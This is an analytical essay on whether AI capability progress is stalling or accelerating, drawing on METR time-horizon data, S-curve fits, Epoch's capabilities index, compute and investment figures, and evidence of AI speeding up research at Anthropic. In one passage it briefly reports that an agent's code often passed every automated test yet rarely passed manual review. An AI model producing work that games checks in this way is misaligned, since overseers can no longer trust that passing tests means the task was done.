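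Errors in METR's estimates of task length also inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated. Barry's rough correction cuts these horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible. A 30% cut is half a doubling, or about two months of progress. Since the bias grows as horizons approach the longest tasks in the test, it would be more likely to hide the start of a slowdown than to imitate one.

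*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced METR's new set of longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did much worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

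### The S-curve of February 2026

The claim that AI progress has already begun to slow comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted a logistic curve to the 15 models that had set records up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth was already slowing. They considered continued exponential growth plausible too, and presented the fit to show how little the data could rule out, not as a forecast.

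A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the bend. The record horizon in June 2025 was about 1.7 hours, so the fitted ceiling must have been between three and four hours. The table compares this ceiling with METR's readings, the last of which uses the new tasks.

| Model | METR published | Horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 hours | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1.8 hours | 0.8 to 3.9 |
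| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 1.4 to 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 |

METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was already above the ceiling, and METR had published it seven weeks before the date on the preprint. The range for Opus 4.5 was wide enough that this alone did not refute the fit. Opus 4.6 was much stronger evidence against it, because even the bottom of its range was above four hours. The new tasks may account for some of the gap. But if they had raised the ceiling by 55%, as they raised GPT-5's horizon, it would have been five or six hours, which is still only at the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6.

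Scott Alexander was therefore right, in his May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, that the next model did not fit the S-curve. That result counts against only that S-curve and its ceiling. Anyone can still fit an S-curve with a later bend to the longer record.

Ge and colleagues' error measure helps explain the miss. They compared curves by squared error in minutes, which was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. On that measure, a 20% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes counts about 1,000 times as much as a 20% error on the first GPT-4's 5.4 minutes, so the fit depended almost entirely on the last few models. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves aren't directly comparable.

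Their second model is more interesting because it describes a mechanism. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for extra training that teaches the model to reason step by step before answering. The fit put the first bend in November 2024 and the second on 6 June 2026. If this model is right, growth stays exponential only as long as new techniques keep replacing exhausted ones. Alexander's example of a trend that flattened works the same way. Propellers, turbojets and their successors each improved until they reached a limit, and the airspeed record stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology.

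The evidence for the second bend is weak because Ge and colleagues estimated it from AI models released at least six months earlier. They also prove that, in a simplified version of their growth model, growth can only slow as each technique passes its bend. METR's doubling time got shorter instead, although the full growth model allows for this by having reasoning start to contribute in late 2024.

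### Why the bend is hard to see in advance

Some algebra shows how late an S-curve reveals itself. The logistic curve y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), with ceiling L, starts out close to the exponential E = L·e^(k(t − m)). Dividing one by the other gives:

y / E = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − m))) = 1 − y/L

The percentage by which the logistic curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10% below the exponential at 10% of the ceiling and 50% below at the bend, which is halfway to the ceiling. Suppose, for illustration, that time horizons have a ceiling of 64 hours.

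| Time from the bend | Exponential | Logistic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doubling times before | 8 hours | 7.1 hours | 1.1 |
| 2 before | 16 hours | 12.8 hours | 1.25 |
| 1 before | 32 hours | 21.3 hours | 1.5 |
| At the bend | 64 hours | 32 hours | 2 |
| 1 after | 128 hours | 42.7 hours | 3 |
| 2 after | 256 hours | 51.2 hours | 5 |

METR's margin of error has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for recent models, so a single measurement cannot distinguish the two curves until about the bend. In this example, METR's old tasks would have stopped giving reliable measurements at 16 hours, when the gap between the curves was still only 25%.

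Several measurements together can reveal a bend in the curve somewhat earlier, and Kwa notes that comparisons between models are more precise than the estimates of each model's horizon. However, METR runs all the models on largely the same tasks, so averaging more models doesn't remove a flaw in the tasks. The true exponential is also unknown, and fitting one to the data will absorb part of the shortfall into a slightly longer doubling time.

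METR argues against fitting a logistic (S-shaped) curve because small changes in the early data can greatly change the fitted ceiling. METR also calls the logistic curve a poor fit because progress has not slowed, but a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would fit about as well as an exponential.

### Evidence from other measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, looked for changes of pace on four measures:

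- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a machine-learning test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. On the first three measures, two straight lines worked best, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

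Of the eight curves tested, one was a straight line, five could only speed up, and just two allowed the slope to fall. None was an S-curve. The test is good evidence that progress accelerated when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but weaker evidence about whether it has begun to slow since.

The WeirdML result could mean that the acceleration is limited to the skills companies train hardest. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI also warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in slope.

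ECI has the longest range of the four because it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. It estimates every model's ability and every question's difficulty together, on a scale where a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds of solving a given question by a fixed factor. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year for two years.

In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the score beat the earlier trend, under which a five-point gain took about four months. A week later GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record, so the gain doesn't depend on one company's model. Scores have risen about 19 points a year since August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. This rate is a crude measure because it uses only two endpoints, but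 it shows no sign of a slowdown after June 2026, the date of the bend in Ge and colleagues' second model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) points to a larger acceleration at one company. It estimates that Anthropic's progress on ECI has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In dprkay's Shortform (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a single jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Progress is faster under both interpretations, but by different amounts.

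### Whether the scale distorts the trend

The trend in AI time horizons could look exponential because of how METR converts results into hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models in October without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. It found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

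This matters less for the trend than it first appears. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's underlying ability directly, without converting it to hours, and after rescaling the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's plot is therefore a good record of relative ability even where its hours are wrong, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth it shows. They do warn that if METR adds longer tasks, some stretches of the scale may again be unusually flat or steep, so an apparent bend in the curve could come from the tasks rather than the models.

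ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion by treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

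Other critics dispute the size of METR's horizons, and some dispute the pace of growth. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR ignores how much difficulty varies between tasks of the same length. Correcting this would lower the whole curve but change forecasts by no more than about a year. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed, and finds that their length doubles every 1.9 months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than benchmarks imply.

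Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale with units of equal size, so "exponential" and "slowing" have no fixed meaning. I think he is right about gentle changes of pace, since stretching part of the axis can turn an acceleration into a slowdown.

A flat line stays flat on any scale, so the objection weakens claims of a slowdown more than claims of a complete stall.

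### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Alexander's post lists forecasters who expected a trend to level off too soon. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would flatten, and official forecasters repeatedly predicted that growth in solar power would stop rising. He ranks the S-curve of Ge and colleagues first. The list is a fair warning, but he chose the examples to illustrate one kind of error. Simon's chess forecast and the robotaxi deadlines were wrong in the opposite direction, since progress came later than predicted.

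Recent forecasts of AI progress have missed both ways.

| Forecast or expectation | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 8-hour horizon by August 2025 | GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours, and the record passed 8 hours around January 2026 | About 5 months too fast |
| 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August 2025 | The best score that month was about 75% | Too fast |
| 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February 2026 | Perhaps 6 months too slow |

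The first row comes from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt had found the arguments for such fast progress reasonably compelling but had not committed to them. The second comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapidly automated AI research, and a commenter in tdko's Shortform (2025) pointed out that the forecast was missed. The third is the median guess that Cotra made in January and, by March, called much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The six-month estimate assumes a doubling every four months after February, because METR's old tasks could not measure a time horizon of 24 hours.

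*AI 2027* seemed too fast in August 2025 but too slow by November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) judged that AI was speeding up AI research about five months ahead of the scenario, and moved the forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher earlier, to 2027. That revision relies heavily on METR's estimate for Anthropic, which has a wide range and rests on redacted evidence.

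These forecasts were off by about half a year, far less than the decades by which Simon and others missed, but they looked only months ahead. Longer forecasts depend on assumptions that the data barely constrain. Kwa points out that one setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls how quickly successive doublings get easier, can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. The ECI scores of November 2026 show no sign of a slowdown yet, but the forecast also covers 2027.

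### How late a slowdown would show

An S-curve that initially doubles every four months would be half as high as the matching exponential at its bend, a third as high four months after the bend and a fifth as high eight months after it. Given METR's margins of error, the slowdown would probably become noticeable between four and eight months after the bend. The last time horizons that METR's old tasks could measure well date from early 2026, so they make a bend before the autumn of 2025 unlikely but provide little evidence about a later one.

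ECI data run to November 2026 and show progress at least as fast as before. A slowdown that began in the second half of 2026 could still be too recent to see. There is also much less evidence about work that can't be scored automatically, which METR has only just begun to measure. Under the five-year definition, even a complete halt in December 2026 would not count as a stall until the end of 2031.

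## Which causes of past stalls are present today

Progress in the six histories repeatedly stalled because a method stopped turning extra compute or data into better results, funders and customers lost interest, or a system that impressed in demonstrations did badly in ordinary use. AI companies published unusually detailed evidence on all of these causes in 2025 and 2026. Current progress could also slow because people decide to slow it, or speed up because AI now helps with AI research. Neither factor played much part in the earlier cases.

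### Growth in compute, algorithms and data

The compute used to train leading models doubled every 18 months between 1952 and 2010 and every six months between 2010 and 2022, according to figures quoted in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025). For the largest models since late 2015, it doubled every ten months.

Algorithms have also become more efficient, so developers need less compute for the same result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. After three years at that rate, the same result would take 1/216 as much compute.

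Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that an Anthropic researcher confirmed this total includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that, because the claim covers only most of the models, a few could have been much larger.

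Compute also matters because researchers use it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The evidence on data is more indirect. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning to improve it on tasks such as coding and science problems. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) compares the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

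| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was by far the best at predicting text, which gained it ten points over GPT-4o. But o1 gained 15.5 points without predicting text any better, presumably through reinforcement learning. Three Claude Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025 were also nearly equal at predicting text, but they scored 130, 133 and 140, a gain of about 15 points a year. This was close to the pace of the whole frontier at the time. So a shortage of new text would not have stopped progress in those years.

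### What would exhaust each input

Money would probably be the first limit on compute growth. If training compute keeps doubling every ten months, it will double 12 times in ten years. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, cheaper hardware will account for five of those doublings. The other seven would have to come from higher spending, which would turn a $1 billion training run into a $128 billion one. Growth at this rate cannot last many more years unless revenue grows enormously.

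People have expected diminishing returns to spending for some time. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, estimated that increasing a training budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the share of computer programs a model got right from about 65% to 75%. A billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model 90%. But the record was already above those figures when CSET published them, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. The estimate describes one method with everything else fixed, as do the shrinking gains from extra speech recordings.

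Data could run short in two ways. The supply of human-written text is limited, and reinforcement learning needs tasks with answers that a program or a reliable judge can score. The second limit is probably more important now. Companies can generate huge numbers of programming and mathematics problems, but nobody has an easy way to score a research plan.

Algorithmic progress depends on new ideas, which are the hardest input to forecast, as the long wait for backpropagation showed. If Kaplan is right about what has driven recent progress, the current run depends mostly on algorithmic progress, which could stall with less warning than the other inputs. The 2026 ECI scores show no sign of such a stall.

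### Money and demand

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The count includes data centres, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

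This spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeds the cash from their operations. They can borrow to cover the difference for some time, but not indefinitely. Past AI booms also relied heavily on a few funders, and the first one ended when DARPA and the British government withdrew their support.

Demand for AI is much stronger today than demand for machine translation was in the 1960s. ALPAC found that the US government had more translators than it could use, so better machine translation would not have filled a shortage. Customer spending on AI is now growing quickly. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

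Revenue is evidence of demand but only weak evidence of profit, and the 2026 figure is extrapolated from part of a year. Three more years of eightfold growth would multiply revenue by 512, so growth has to slow even if the technology keeps improving. If investors have counted on more than customers will pay, spending could fall sharply.

Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, gave a funding shortfall as one possible cause of a plateau, when the leading AI companies had made no substantial profit. Leicht expected the plateau to be temporary. Chips would keep getting cheaper during it, so progress could restart explosively once money or a new idea arrived. The 2012 ImageNet result supports this, since Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on graphics processors that had been improving for other reasons.

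A funding cut would also slow technical progress more now than it did in most subfields in the 1980s. Speech recognition improved through the second AI winter partly because small groups could afford the research. Few groups could afford to train a leading language model without a very large company's backing. However, data centres that companies have already built would keep running after a crash, and computing time would probably cost less.

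### Benchmark scores and daily work

Like the translation program of 1954, today's models may do well on tests and much worse on the jobs people give them. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their own staff's AI agents perform.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI system to classify researchers' requests to an agent by how long a person would need to complete them and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

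OpenAI updated the figures in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

Naam compared these internal records with benchmark results by converting models' Epoch index scores into METR time horizons at an 80% success rate. The best model available on 1 September had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons were therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam used the benchmark estimate for each company's own model instead, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

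The 12-minute figure is compatible with agents finishing nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks if success falls slowly as tasks get longer and agents also fail many short tasks. On METR's standard curve with β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, while OpenAI's figures suggest a ratio closer to a tenth. The gap between tests and use is therefore mostly due to reliability, and it would look much smaller at a 50% success rate.

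Critics made three objections, which Naam's essay lists in an addendum:

- **The index may be the wrong measure.** Converting index scores to hours is risky beyond about 16 hours, where METR's old tasks stopped giving reliable readings. This weakens the 26.7-hour figure more than the ratios of 33 and 41.
- **Anthropic may be far ahead.** Anthropic has not published comparable data, so its staff could be getting much better results. This could help to explain the ratio of 133, but not the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's model with itself.
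- **Some tasks may be impossible.** Benchmark designers remove tasks that nobody can do, but employees may ask for them without knowing. Suppose that 15% of requests are impossible. An agent then has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and on METR's curve with β = 1 that cuts the measured horizon to a quarter of its true length.

A fourth reason for the gap is that METR and companies measure task length differently. METR defines a two-hour task as one that would take a capable newcomer to the project two hours. An employee who knows the code might finish it in half an hour, and the company's records could count it as a half-hour task. Together, these explanations could account for a good part of the 33-fold gap, though probably not all of it.

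In judging whether progress is stalling, the trend in these internal figures matters more than their level. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasted, benchmarks would be overstating progress as well as ability. Still, agents are doing real work, which the 1954 program never did. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth more than $600 a day at public prices, and agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour.

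### Gains where answers can be checked

The fastest gains are in coding and mathematics, where programs can score the answers, but work that passes an automatic check may still not do the job. METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks and found its code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. METR's assessment of Anthropic likewise limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader ability uncertain. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal share of agents' output in August 2026, though researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

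OpenAI's results by task fit this pattern only loosely. Checking a training run is easy to score, but so is much inference code, which can be tested for correctness and speed. Agents still failed most of the complex inference-code tasks, so difficulty clearly matters as well as how easily a task can be scored.

In the six histories, whether a subfield had an automatic score did little to predict whether it recovered from a stall. But none of the older methods learned directly from scores on the scale that language models do now. If progress depends on a supply of checkable tasks, it could continue in programming but level off in work that needs judgement. Most benchmarks are also made of checkable tasks, so they would be slow to show this difference.

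### Stopping by decision

People can also decide to stop a trend. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would pass each limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected to relying on loss. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so GPT-4o and o1 would fall under the same limit despite the 15.5-point gap between them. Companies could also change their measured loss by adjusting how they train or test, and a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

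In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting how companies use their chips. In their example, research on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. They think auditors could verify this to within about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

Others want the option to slow down or an outright ban. In a joint statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, signatories including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence write that society "may need the option to buy time" but that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would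 Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The bill has not become law.

A narrow limit can fail to slow a company, as happened at OpenAI. In August 2026, it restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The compute assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% in the following week, but expanded work on other models offset about 85% of the decline, so total compute use hardly changed.

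The closest precedent in the six histories for an industry-wide pause is California's 2023 suspension of Cruise's driverless permits, which stopped one company while Waymo's service kept growing. An industry-wide pause would have to last five years before its flat results counted as a stall. Unlike in earlier stalls, researchers could resume when the restriction ended, without first finding a new method.

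### AI that speeds up AI research

None of the six subfields owed its fast progress to research done by its own products; IBM's speech recognisers, for example, did not design better ones. In 2026, AI agents write code, run experiments and monitor training runs for the people building the next models, and METR tried to measure how much this matters at Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. The team compared the pace of progress since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The table gives the main estimates as multiples of the earlier pace.

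| Estimate | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's AECI scores | 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI scores including other developers' models | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably helped to start the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet contribute highly significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help.

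The evidence Anthropic redacted includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that this material could help other AI developers move faster. This is plausible, since a list of techniques that worked would be useful to a competitor. But the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the part of the argument that matters most for a stall. Mowshowitz concludes from METR's work that nobody has observed a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this.

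There are still reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic, finding its evidence about automated research inadequate and its staff survey too small and poorly framed to show much. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

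Anthropic's estimates were similar. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. Forecasters had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance of reaching 1.7 times by November.

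### How much faster researchers would have to be

A doubled pace of progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates it in three steps:

1. Capability grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, because (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
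2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Algorithms that improve two to three times as fast then require four to nine times as much labour.
3. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each new gain takes more work. After several months at the faster pace, the boost needed today may be about tenfold.

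Anthropic's staff report a boost of about twelvefold, which seems to confirm the estimate, but METR warned in its May review that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

The second step depends heavily on how much compute matters. Douglas and Verstyuk estimate that labour has a weight of 0.8 and compute 0.2, based on the share of revenue that research organisations spend on wages. With those weights, algorithms that improve two to three times as fast would need only 2.4 to 4 times as much labour. Wages are probably a much smaller share of costs at an AI company that spends billions on chips, so Cotra's figure is likely closer to the truth, but the difference between the estimates shows how uncertain this step is.

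A tenfold boost is also hard to reconcile with how agents perform. Research can go ten times as fast only if the work people still do takes at most a tenth of the time the research used to take, however quickly AI does the rest. Yet at OpenAI, people intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Either Anthropic's agents are much better than OpenAI's, the interventions are very quick, or the true boost is less than tenfold.

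### What faster research does to the risk of a stall

AI labour could postpone a stall by offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Companies cannot hire researchers fast enough to offset it for long, but they can run more agents if they have the chips. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottleneck as companies run more agents, and thinks compute may be another.

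Faster research also reaches any ceiling sooner. If a method has a fixed amount of improvement left, doubling the pace of research would use it up in half the time. The hazard rate would then apply per unit of progress rather than per year, so at twice the pace the rate of about 4% a year from the eleven technology records would become about 8%.

Language models' ability to do research might also shorten a stall. When perceptrons and expert systems stopped improving, the failed systems could not help researchers find a replacement. Language models would keep whatever research ability they had when their progress stopped, and companies could use them to develop the next method.
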